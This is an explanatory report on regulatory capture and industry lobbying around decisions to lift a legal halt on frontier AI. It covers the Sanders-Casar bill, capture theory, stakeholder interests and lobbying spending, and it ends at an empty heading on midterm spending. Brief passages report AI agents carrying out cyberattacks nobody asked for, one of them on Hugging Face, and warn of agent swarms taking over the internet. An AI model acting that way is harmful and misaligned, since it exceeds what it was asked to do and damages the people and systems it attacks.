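# Industry capture and lobbying pressure on decisions to lift a halt on frontier AI

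## What lifting a halt involves and what regulatory capture means

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some lawmakers want governments to stop companies from developing such systems until adequate safety rules exist. A halt, in this sense, is a legally binding stop that lasts until certain conditions hold. The formal decision to lift it may fall to a regulator, a panel of experts or a legislature, and may allow all development to resume or only part of it. Companies that build frontier AI and their investors lose money while a halt lasts, and security agencies may fear losing an advantage over rival states, so all of them have reasons to try to sway the decision. Scholars call it regulatory capture when an industry steers a public decision away from the public interest and towards its own.

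As far as public reporting shows, no government had imposed or lifted a binding halt on frontier AI by early December 2026. There were only a handful of bills and some promises by companies. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, lists three of the promises. Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and OpenAI had said it would "halt further development". Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause the scaling of its models, or delay their release, if the technology outran its safeguards. Under such promises, the company itself decides when to stop and when to start again. A legal halt gives both decisions to a person or body outside the company, which gives companies a reason to try to influence whoever decides.

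### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and place a temporary pause on advanced AI, so a decision to lift would concern only the pause.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence in two ways. A system falls under the ban if it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also does if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. According to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the bill defines advanced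 AI as any system whose training took 10^25 or more arithmetic operations.

The two definitions determine which systems may come back. A company whose system is near the line between them would gain a great deal if officials read "a broad range" narrowly, because the system would then move from the permanent ban to the pause. Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify their own functions. Stan describes self-modification only as a warning sign. Either way, someone would have to judge whether a particular model has the characteristic, and the developer would have a strong interest in the answer.

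The pause would begin at once. According to Stan, it would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Sanders and Casar add that the department must have a process for reviewing models. These conditions concern the department's readiness, and none requires anyone to show that frontier AI has become safe to develop. Safety would be judged later, company by company, because any firm wanting to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter, in effect a licence, from the department. The firm would also have to submit its plans before development and, as Roll Call reported, obtain final approval before releasing a system to the public.

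The halt would therefore end in stages, first for the whole industry when the department is ready, and then for each company when it receives its charter. Companies could lobby at either stage. A company could urge the White House to fill the department's posts quickly and with sympathetic people. It could argue for thin rules, which may be just as "clear" as demanding ones. Or it could leave the dispute over the pause to others and concentrate on getting its own charter. Opponents of AI development could also press Congress to underfund the department. If the department couldn't afford a full staff, the pause could last for years without anyone having decided that it should.

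Sanders and Casar do not say in their summary who would certify that the department is ready. They propose an Artificial Intelligence Advisory Board, whose expert members would give the department "independent scientific and technical advice", but do not specify who would choose the members or what would make them independent. Nor do they mention conflicts of interest, meaning financial, career or institutional stakes that could bias a member's judgement. The summary is short, so the bill itself may cover these points. A reader of the full text should look for them first, since many of the people who know frontier AI best work, or have worked, for the companies that build it. The department would be a cabinet-level agency, so the president would nominate its head, subject to the Senate's consent.

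A person who violated or tried to get around the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and a company could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a phrase that usually means forced dissolution. With penalties this severe, few companies would risk secretly evading the pause. Companies would instead try to change the law or get the pause lifted.

The bill, which did not yet have a number when Roll Call covered its release, has poor prospects. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder AI rules, and reported that President Trump had resisted calls for more oversight. The bill will lapse if it has not become law when the Congress that received it ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to start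 again. A British bill against superintelligence also has poor prospects. The non-profit ControlAI drew it up and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a kind that very rarely becomes law, according to Out-Law News, in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

### Who could lift a halt, and where pressure would reach them

The Sanders-Casar bill relies on a regulator. A regulator acts within a statute, by making rules and granting or refusing permissions, and its staff work on the subject every day. Pressure can reach it through the choice of its leaders, its budget, and the meetings and written comments that feed into a rule. It can also come through the regulator's need for information, which is the hardest of these to address. The legal scholar Dickinson argues in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) that legislatures and agencies cannot gather the detailed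 and fast-changing knowledge that good technology rules require. He cites earlier work on how agencies that lack expertise turn to the regulated industry for guidance. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would face this problem early, because writing rules for the next generation of models would require knowing what those models could do, and the companies waiting for permission to build them would hold most of the relevant data.

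An expert panel may vote on the halt or only advise the officials who decide, as the board in the Sanders-Casar bill would. Advice can still strongly influence the decision, because an official who goes against a panel's published view will have to explain why to Congress and the press. Panels are vulnerable because they are small. On a panel of nine, five votes decide the matter, so a company with ties to three members needs only two more. Companies therefore try to influence who is selected, members' outside income, and the papers members read before they vote, which part-time members seldom have time to check themselves.

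A legislature lifts a halt by passing a law, and some bills would leave that decision to it from the start. One is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced on 25 March and which went to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. It would stop the construction of new data centres, the buildings full of computers where companies train and run AI, until Congress enacts legislation that protects the public from the dangers of AI. The bill would restrict the means of building frontier AI and let work in existing data centres continue, but it is a clear example of leaving the decision to the legislature. Legislators face pressure from lobbying and from their need to win elections. The wording of the condition for ending a halt also matters. If a moratorium ended with any law containing the word "safeguards", the industry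 could get it lifted by supporting a weak law.

Congress can amend or repeal any halt it has enacted, even if it has given a regulator or panel the power to lift it. It can do so in a few lines of a spending bill. A company that fails to persuade the regulator or panel can therefore lobby Congress, so a design that protects only the regulator or panel from industry pressure leaves companies another way to get the halt lifted.

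### Stigler's thesis and its later forms

The modern theory of capture starts with the economist George Stigler. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), he disputed the common assumption that governments regulate industries to protect the public. He argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Dickinson, who quotes the line, pairs it with an explanation from Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). A favourable rule may be worth so much to each of a few firms that they organise to get it, while its cost is spread so thinly over the public that hardly anyone finds it worth organising against.

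In Stigler's version, established firms often want more regulation because licences and similar barriers keep newcomers out. Most commentators on AI still use the word capture in this sense, according to *How Do AI Companies Fine-Tune Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024). This sense fits one part of the Sanders-Casar design quite well. Large developers with big legal and safety departments might readily accept charter conditions that a small competitor could not afford to meet, and Dickinson expects the largest technology firms to shape AI rules in this way. The decision to end the pause is open to the opposite kind of capture, in which the department lets development resume too early or under rules that are too weak. Wei and colleagues define capture broadly enough to cover both kinds, as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry influence on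 policymakers.

Capture also comes in degrees. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), Daniel Carpenter and David Moss call it strong when it does so much damage that the public would be better off with no regulation, or with an entirely new policy and agency. They call it weak when industry influence makes regulation less useful but the public is still better off with it than without it. Capture would be weak if the Department of Artificial Intelligence lifted the pause with softer reporting rules than its own scientists wanted, but still refused charters to the most careless developers. It would probably be strong if the department gave every applicant a charter without checking and the charters persuaded the public that someone had checked the systems, because false assurance can do more harm than having no assurance.

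The right remedy depends on whether capture is weak or strong. Weak capture calls for repairs to the existing body, such as better rules on conflicts of interest or a source of evidence that the industry does not pay for. If capture is strong, such repairs are not enough, and someone else should make the decision. Dickinson would go further and have lawmakers rarely write technology-specific rules, relying instead on general law such as liability for harm, contract and fraud. His argument has force against creating a new regime, but it is less useful once a halt is in place, because inaction then prolongs the halt and somebody has to choose the terms for ending it. His point about knowledge still applies, since a department that depends on companies for its facts will find it hard to resist their conclusions.

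This dependence is one route to information capture, in which an industry shapes what decision-makers know and which questions they consider. A developer might, for example, send the department 40,000 pages of test logs in the week before a decision, with the one alarming result deep inside. In cultural capture, officials come to share the industry's assumptions because they have the same background as people in the industry, socialise with them or admire them. An official who thinks a famous laboratory's founder is brilliant may stop asking for evidence. Both kinds of capture can happen without a bribe or campaign donation, and they are harder to write rules against than payments because the official may sincerely believe that the decision was independent.

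### Industry input that is not capture

A body deciding on a halt should not refuse to hear from companies. Wei and colleagues regard some industry participation as inevitable and desirable, particularly in AI, where regulators need technical expertise and information about what companies are doing. A developer improves a draft rule when it shows the department, at a public hearing, that the rule would forbid a harmless kind of research. Wei and colleagues' definition of capture also excludes cases where companies get what they asked for and the public benefits, and cases where a regulator makes a bad decision without industry influence.

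Openly opposing a halt is not in itself regulatory capture. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, published a statement against the Sanders-Casar bill when the sponsors announced it. ITIF (2026) called a ban on advances in AI a "profound mistake" and argued that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Anyone can read those reasons and dispute them. Wei and colleagues point out that a think tank can also serve as a channel for industry influence, but showing that takes evidence about money or contacts, not just the content of an argument.

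The industry is also divided. Cappelletti found that the bill's supporters included a researcher on OpenAI's safety team and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, who was speaking for himself. He also reported that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all recently called for more government oversight. On many questions, each available option will have some companies in favor of it, so companies' support for a decision is poor evidence of capture. Accusations of capture can also be self-serving. Wei and colleagues doubt the sincerity of some, especially those from companies with something to gain.

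A deeper difficulty is that people disagree about what the public interest is. When Wei and colleagues asked experts what AI regulation should achieve, they collected 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of 17 interviews, and no other goal came up in more than seven. Someone who cares most about innovation and someone who cares most about preventing catastrophe could disagree about whether the same early resumption harmed the public, even if every meeting and payment were on record. Proving capture therefore requires a standard for judging the outcome, as well as other evidence. A statute that states the purpose of the halt provides such a standard. The Sanders-Casar conditions, full staffing and clear rules, would let an observer check whether the department existed and had published rules, but they would provide little basis for judging whether it had served the public.

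### Which routes of influence experts name

The interviews with these experts also give an early account of how the AI industry influences US policy. Wei and colleagues held 17 interviews online in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. One was a group interview, so slightly more than 17 people took part. They included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics and other researchers, and people from think tanks, advocacy groups and a philanthropic foundation. Most worked in the United States and a few in Europe. The interviewer showed them a table of possible routes of influence, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most in AI policy at the time. The researchers then coded the transcripts and counted the interviews in which each route came up.

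The table below lists the six most common routes. The examples in the last column illustrate how each might work in a decision to lift a halt, and do not come from the interviews.

| Route of influence | Interviews (of 17) | Possible form in a decision to lift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Officials debate how fast to resume and never ask whether the conditions hold |
| Advocacy | 13 | Company lawyers meet department staff who are drafting the charter rules |
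| Academic capture | 10 | A developer funds the university group whose study the panel relies on |
| Information management | 9 | A developer publishes the tests that its model passed and keeps back the rest |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 | Panel members defer to a celebrated AI scientist on a question outside that person's field |
| Media capture | 7 | News outlets repeat a company's estimate of what the halt costs |

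Much of the list concerns information and ideas. Campaign donations and the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it regulates, are both in Wei and colleagues' framework, but neither made the top six. Most of the experts worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, which is the opposite of Stigler's prediction. Some said that during negotiations over the European Union's AI Act, companies had tried to raise the computing threshold so that fewer models would count as advanced. A company facing a halt could try to raise the Sanders-Casar threshold of 10^25 operations in the same way, and a higher threshold would free its models from the halt without any formal decision to lift it.

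The counts show how many interviews mentioned a route, and a route that everyone mentions may still change few decisions. The researchers showed interviewees a table, which probably prompted some of the answers. Wei and colleagues chose interviewees partly by convenience and referral, and approached nobody then working for a developer of general-purpose AI, so the people who do the influencing had no chance to describe it or to object. They defend the sample size by noting that similar studies found no new themes after about as many interviews, and that few people worked on AI policy in early 2024. That is a reasonable defence of the list of routes, but the ranking is still unreliable, and a gap of two or three interviews between neighbouring rows means very little. Most of the interviewees did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured at the time, though many were uneasy about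 how much influence the industry had.

The effect of delay is another reason not to apply the ranking directly to a halt. In early 2024 the United States had few binding rules on frontier AI, so a company that wanted to stay unregulated could succeed by delaying new ones. Under a halt, delay works against the company, because development stays illegal until someone acts. Procedural obstruction, another route in the framework, would therefore be more useful to people who want the halt to continue. Companies would need a decision on favourable terms, which gives them even more reason to influence the agenda, because a department that spends its time on how to resume may treat the question of whether to resume as already settled.

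## Who gains from resuming development and who gains from the halt

Anyone deciding whether to lift a halt will hear from many parties with a stake in the decision, few of whom will volunteer how large their stake is. Staff can prepare by drawing up a register of interests, which lists the parties the decision would affect and estimates what each would gain or lose. Parliaments often keep registers of their own members' interests, but this one covers the people who will try to influence the decision, whichever outcome they want.

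### Drawing up the register

Staff should start the register when the halt begins, before the parties have settled on their arguments. For each party, they would record what changes if development resumes a month earlier, roughly how much that is worth, how many others share the gain, and where the figures come from. Using a month as the unit lets staff compare a developer's lost sales with a lender's missed repayments. Dates also matter, because a company that plans to sell shares to the public in June will push harder for a decision in May than for one in July.

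| Party | Possible gain from early resumption | Possible gain from a longer halt | Records to request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Developers | Sales of new models, a higher valuation | Lower training costs, no new models from rivals | Revenue by model, training budgets, listing plans |
| Shareholders | Growth in the value of their shares | Usually none, unless they own the market leader | Holdings across the whole industry |
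| Lenders | Borrowers who can repay | Usually none | Repayment dates and loan conditions |
| Chip makers | Orders for training hardware | Usually none | Order books, stakes in developers |
| Data-centre firms | Tenants for new buildings | Less competition for existing buildings | Leases, debts, power contracts |
| Military and intelligence agencies | More capable systems | A lead, if the halt exempts their own work | Contracts, classified assessments |
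| Professions that AI competes with | Cheaper tools | Less competition for their services | Positions of professional bodies |
| Advocacy groups against AI development | Usually none | Donations and public attention | Main donors, budgets |
| Officials | Credit for growth | No blame for an accident | Past statements, targets set by ministers |

One company can belong in several rows. *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) lists the large technology companies that had invested in leading AI laboratories. Nvidia, which makes the chips, held stakes in three of the five companies on its list. Alphabet had invested in Anthropic while owning Google DeepMind, one of Anthropic's main competitors. These holdings will have changed since 2023, but staff who enter each company only once, under its main business, would still miss much of its interest in the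 decision.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors that its total addressable market was about 30 trillion dollars. That is the revenue available if every conceivable customer bought, so it is a poor guide to the cost of a one-month halt. Karpf also mentions that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row, which is more useful because a company that has only recently stopped losing money may not be able to wait long. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that both companies needed fresh capital before their planned listings. A halt would make that capital harder to raise. The prospectus that a company must publish before listing is probably the best single source for its entry in the register, because the company is legally liable for misleading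 investors.

Lenders and shareholders care about different dates. A shareholder's gain from an AI boom has no upper limit, but a lender gets back at most the loan and the interest, so a lender mainly wants development to resume before the borrower runs out of money. Data-centre firms are in a similar position to the borrower, because they owe payments on land, buildings and power whether or not anyone is training a model there.

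The gains to military and intelligence agencies are harder to estimate. These agencies want capabilities, and they may describe the value of those capabilities only in secret, where outsiders can't check it. An agency may also ask for an exemption from the halt and, if it gets one, could come to prefer that the halt continue for everyone else. The government as a whole also has a financial stake. ABC News describes AI as a major driver of recent US economic growth and reports that President Trump has struck deals with technology firms that tie the economy more closely to their success. A table of who gains may therefore also need a row for whoever appoints the people who decide whether to lift the halt.

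### Why small groups with large stakes organise

Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* helps explain why some of these parties will argue their case and others won't. Olson pointed out that the benefits of a political victory usually go to everyone in the group, including members who did nothing to win it. Each member therefore does best by letting the others contribute, and if they all reason this way, nobody contributes. Before Olson, many political scientists had assumed that people with a common interest would band together to pursue it.

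Group size matters because it changes each member's share of the gain. A member will pay for the whole campaign alone if their share is worth more than the campaign costs. Olson called a group with at least one such member privileged, and he expected it to get at least some of what it wants. In a somewhat larger group, no member will pay for everything, but there are few enough members to notice who isn't contributing, so they can bargain. In very large groups, which he called latent, each share is tiny and nobody notices a missing contribution, so the group stays unorganised unless contributors get something that others don't. In his account, trade unions and farm organisations recruited members by offering services such as insurance or by making membership compulsory, and lobbied as a by-product.

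Frontier developers are a small group of large companies, and probably a privileged one, meaning that at least one member would gain enough from lobbying to pay for it alone. They also have no free-rider problem at the charter stage of the Sanders-Casar design, because a charter benefits only the company that receives it.

Suppose a hypothetical developer loses 2 billion dollars for every month of a halt, and a lobbying campaign would raise the chance of resuming six months early by 1 percentage point, say from 20 to 21 per cent. Resuming six months early would save the company 12 billion dollars, so raising the chance by 1 percentage point is worth 120 million. If the company spent 50 million on the campaign, its expected net gain would be 70 million dollars.

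Suppose also that 100 million citizens each value the protection they get from those six months at 200 dollars. That would be about right if resuming early carried a one-in-ten chance of 200 billion dollars in damage, spread evenly among them. The one-in-ten chance is made up, but the damage is in the range suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misbehaving AI agents might be able to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. When the chance of early resumption rises by 1 percentage point, each citizen loses 2 dollars. Together they lose 200 million dollars, 80 million more than the developer gains, but hardly anyone will give up an evening to save 2 dollars.

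A citizen's reason to act is worth less than 2 dollars, because one letter to the department would not cancel out the campaign. If cancelling it out took 100,000 letters, each would be worth about two thousandths of a cent to its author. A person who valued the protection a hundred times as much, at 20,000 dollars, would still gain only a fifth of a cent.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Two such developers would gain 240 million dollars, more than the citizens lose. Even one developer would gain more than the citizens lose if they valued the protection at less than 120 dollars each. The case also leaves out customers, who might lose a great deal by waiting. A panel therefore can't use this arithmetic to decide whether a halt should end, but it can use it to avoid the common mistake of assuming that the side it hears from less has less at stake.

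A well-known weakness of Olson's theory is that large, scattered groups do sometimes organise, as environmentalists have, partly because people join for moral reasons and partly because someone else pays. In a 1983 survey of American interest groups, Jack Walker found that many had started with money from foundations, wealthy individuals or the government. AI has such patrons too. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, thinks the philanthropic sector has ample interest in paying for AI governance. Citizens may then have an advocate, but a few donors choose who it is and what they work on. A more predictable solution is for the government to pay for one. Many US states employ a lawyer to argue for household customers when an electricity company wants to raise its prices. A halt statute could create a similar office, although the officials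 who appoint and fund the advocate would then be worth lobbying as well.

### Interests in keeping a halt

The industry itself can press to keep a halt longer than the public interest requires. Stigler's point that regulation can keep newcomers out applies to AI because compliance is largely a fixed cost, as Vipra and Korinek explain. In 2023 they warned that more regulation, which the heads of Google and OpenAI had both asked for, could cement those companies' position whatever their intentions.

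A halt could protect the leading company even more directly. Training a frontier model is expensive, but running a finished one costs little per use. If the halt covers development but leaves existing models on sale, the company with the best model can keep selling it without paying to train the next one or facing a new model from a challenger. The developer in the earlier example might lose 2 billion dollars a month in new sales, but save 1.5 billion in training costs and keep 800 million in sales that a rival's next model would have taken. It would then be 300 million a month better off under the halt. The register should therefore record a developer's net position, and staff should not treat an announced loss of 2 billion as the halt's full effect on the developer.

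It is unclear how common this motive is. Ball argues that technology companies have very rarely lobbied for rules that would keep competitors out, and that large ones have more often found ways to profit from existing rules. One of Vipra and Korinek's own examples fits his view fairly well. Google, Microsoft and others pressed the European Union to regulate the businesses that use general-purpose AI rather than the companies that build it, which looks more like avoiding a burden than imposing one on rivals. A long halt would also shrink a leader's advantage, as competitors caught up to whatever level the law still allowed. And a company about to sell shares needs investors to believe in its growth. A leader is therefore most likely to favour a short halt, or one followed by charter conditions that it already meets.

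Protecting the leaders can benefit the public. Vipra and Korinek report the argument that a few developers are easier to monitor than many, and that fierce competition tempts companies to skimp on safety research. They counter that a handful of rich companies could also build dangerous systems faster and would have more power to capture their regulator. A panel that hears a market leader argue for having fewer developers should ask about these risks too.

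Other industries might want a halt to last because AI threatens their income. Ball names education, health care, financial services, law and the media, which together make up a significant share of the US economy. He fears that a central regulator would give them all one place to lobby for slower AI development, and would settle disputes that belong in a legislature. Olson's by-product theory makes the worry more plausible, since doctors and lawyers already pay for professional bodies that could do this lobbying at little extra cost. Ball uses the argument to support his own proposal to have private bodies certify developers, but the same professions would also lobby a legislature that decided on a halt itself. They would have reason to present their concern about income as a concern about safety, much as a developer might claim to be concerned about medical progress.

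Advocacy groups have a different kind of stake. A group that warns of catastrophe attracts donors and press attention while people believe the warning, and may lose both if a halt ends and nothing terrible happens. David Sacks, a co-chair of President Trump's council of science advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as the work of a "Doomer Industrial Complex", according to ABC News. Sacks is a venture capitalist, so his accusation belongs in the register too. The interest he describes is real but probably weaker than he implies, because a group can take up a new cause. The March of Dimes, a US charity founded to fight polio, turned to birth defects after vaccines brought polio under control. A group that relies on a single donor with a fixed view would find it harder to change its focus, so staff should ask who a group's main donors are.

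Officials may be cautious because of how the public assigns blame. A regulator that allows something that kills people faces an inquiry and identifiable victims, whereas people who die because it held something back seldom know that it might have helped them. The best-known evidence comes from American drug approval. In 1962, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States, Congress required companies to prove that a new drug was effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He estimated that patients lost far more from the missing drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, a net loss equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 per cent on their drug purchases.

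Critics accepted that fewer drugs had appeared but disputed the conclusions drawn from this. In 1975 Thomas McGuire, Richard Nelson and Thomas Spavins objected to Peltzman's use of market demand to measure a drug's benefit, which is questionable when doctors and patients struggle to tell whether a drug works. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had not made the same change at the time. Drug research had become much less productive in Britain too, though the fall was smaller. They concluded that regulation explained a substantial part of the American decline but not all. Peltzman measured the effects of a law, so his figures can't show whether fear of blame made officials slow.

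Officials hear about lost benefits when the people losing them can organise. In October 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the headquarters of the Food and Drug Administration to demand faster access to experimental treatments, and the agency later sped up approval of drugs for life-threatening diseases. Under a halt on frontier AI, companies could make the harm from waiting just as visible. Amodei opens his essay with the death of his father from a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases in 5 to 10 years. With advocates like him, officials might face blame for delay much sooner than drug regulators did, so they may not always err towards caution.

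### The AI executives at the UN Security Council

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argued for slowing down. On 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill, he and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, took a similar message to the United Nations Security Council. Altman said that "We could lose control of the future to AI", according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026), and Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to find ways to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Altman wanted international standards and fast reporting of incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Both said that a few companies should not set the limits alone. The US government rejected new global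 controls.

They asked for much less than a halt. Amodei writes in his essay that pacing, his word for slowing down, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to have outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents recently carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for, including on the AI company Hugging Face. His plan starts with evaluators working inside each company, which Anthropic has promised to accept unilaterally. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian states.

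There is decent evidence that the warnings are sincere. Amodei writes that he has called for regulation for years, even when people accused him of seeking regulatory capture. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models, which is costly if the pause lasts. Both men contradicted a president who calls such fears a hoax and whose goodwill is valuable to their companies. Even Karpf, a severe critic, grants that Amodei believes what he writes.

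Karpf nevertheless argues that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic. In his view, Anthropic wants the government to make its competitors do the testing and auditing that it already does, and Amodei is not worried enough to delay the sale of shares. The investment analyst Harrison Rolfes told the Associated Press that the largest companies were using safety to build "a wall or a moat" against smaller ones, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI’s controlled* (2026). He also thought they wanted to please investors before their listings and to prepare for a political shift at the November midterm elections. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said the companies benefit in a different way, because talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, such as its use in war. Albergotti (2026), in *Pacing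 the frontier is more about business models than AI models*, suggests that spending billions on a race to build the biggest models may be a poor sales pitch. A company that wants to spend less could find an agreed slowdown convenient.

The two readings are compatible. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would not require developers to sacrifice commercial advantage, and he told the Security Council that Anthropic believed it had the industry's best record of preventing these risks. He may well be right on both points, and they are also what a company would want its customers and investors to hear. Both companies released new models within about a week of first calling for a slower pace, which looks bad, but those models may have posed little risk, so the releases are not decisive either.

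Other speakers at the session had interests of their own. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the council that open-source AI had helped his team fight off an attack by AI agents in July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders*). His company distributes open models, so it would lose more from a halt that covered them than from one that exempted them. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who does not speak for a developer, told the council that AI companies admit to catastrophic risks and called for licences for frontier AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He founded a non-profit that works on safer designs, which gives him a smaller stake.

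A body deciding on a halt can't assume that a developer who supports strict conditions is acting against its own interest, because the developer may expect to meet those conditions before its competitors do. Staff can test this by asking each company to comment on conditions that would hurt it in particular. If Anthropic supported a safety test that its newest model failed and OpenAI's passed, that support would be much better evidence of concern about safety than anything either company said in New York.

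## Lobbying and election spending aimed at legislators

US law requires companies and campaign groups to report part of what they spend on lobbying and election advertisements. These reports are a better guide to how hard the industry might push Congress to end a halt than speeches and essays like Amodei's, which cost a company little.

### How money could reach a vote on a halt

If a company wanted Congress to end a halt, its lobbyists would probably begin by drafting a bill, because few congressional offices have staff who could write a good one on frontier AI. In 2013 The New York Times found that more than 70 of the 85 lines in a House bill to loosen a rule on derivatives trading reflected recommendations from the bank Citigroup. Once a member agreed to introduce the bill, the lobbyists would visit other offices, starting with the committee that must approve it, and bring estimates of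 what the halt had cost each member's district.

Election spending works more slowly, by changing who is in Congress when the vote comes. Most of it passes through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Of the two main super PAC networks in AI, Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws, while Public First wants stronger safeguards, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. Each network has one committee for Democrats, another for Republicans, and an affiliated non-profit that does not have to name its donors, according to Citation Needed, Molly White's newsletter, which tracks technology companies' political money.

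A threat to spend against a legislator can work without any spending. If a group with $20 million in the bank has defeated one prominent opponent, other members can see that voting against it might lose them their seats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) traces this model to Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that built a huge fund to punish candidates who wanted rules it disliked and to reward allies in both parties. *The Iceberg Theory of Campaign Contributions* (Chamon and Kaplan, 2013) argues that such threats help explain why interest groups give so little compared with what they stand to gain. If a member gives in, the group never has to spend the money, and campaign-finance records contain no trace of what happened.

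Congress might also end a halt without a separate vote, by adding an unrelated provision, known as a rider, to a large spending bill. Congress passes these bills against a deadline, so a member who dislikes a rider has to weigh it against a government shutdown. In December 2015 Congress used a spending bill to end a 40-year ban on exporting most American crude oil, after a campaign by oil producers. Democrats got longer tax credits for wind and solar power in exchange. The same law barred the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, from finishing a rule that would have made companies disclose their political spending. Congress could end a halt on frontier AI as it ended the export ban, or it could leave the halt in law and bar the regulator from spending money to enforce it.

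In 2025 lawmakers allied with President Trump tried to suspend enforcement of state AI laws for ten years through a rider on a large budget bill, Bloomberg Government reported. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A push to limit state AI laws failed twice in Congress that year because members of both parties opposed it, according to NOTUS. In December Trump took a weaker step toward the same goal by signing an order that told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court.

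### What companies spend on lobbying

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip maker Nvidia together spent about 7.5 million dollars on federal lobbying from July to September 2026, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, a review of the filings by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. That was 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about 37 million dollars since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

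Older technology companies spend more on lobbying than Anthropic and OpenAI do. In the first quarter, Meta spent 7.1 million dollars, Amazon 4.4 million and Google 2.9 million, while Anthropic spent 1.6 million and OpenAI 1 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Anthropic's spending had more than quadrupled from a year earlier. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent 5.9 million in the third quarter. Companies do not have to divide their totals by subject, so nobody outside Meta can tell how much of that went to lobbying on frontier AI.

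Estimates of lobbying spending for the same quarter can differ. POGO's percentages imply that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about 6.1 million dollars in total from April to June. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) put OpenAI and Anthropic at 3.17 million together and Nvidia below Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly 2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), so the total for all three should be under 5.2 million. The gap may come from late corrections to the filings or from double counting, because outside lobbying firms also report the fees that companies should already include in their own reports.

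Totals based on lobbying firms' earnings are much larger. Firms in Washington received almost 130 million dollars for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* (2026). But that sum includes work for clients such as a hospital group that asks about AI in medical billing. Public Citizen's *One in Four Federal Lobbyists Now Work on AI* counts more than 3,500 lobbyists who worked on AI that year, with clients in health care, finance, media and defence as well as software. Most of them would probably have little to do with a vote on a halt.

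Companies could spend more than any of these amounts under a halt. The hypothetical developer in the previous section, which loses 2 billion dollars a month, would lose 7.5 million dollars in less than three hours.

### What each side spent on the midterms

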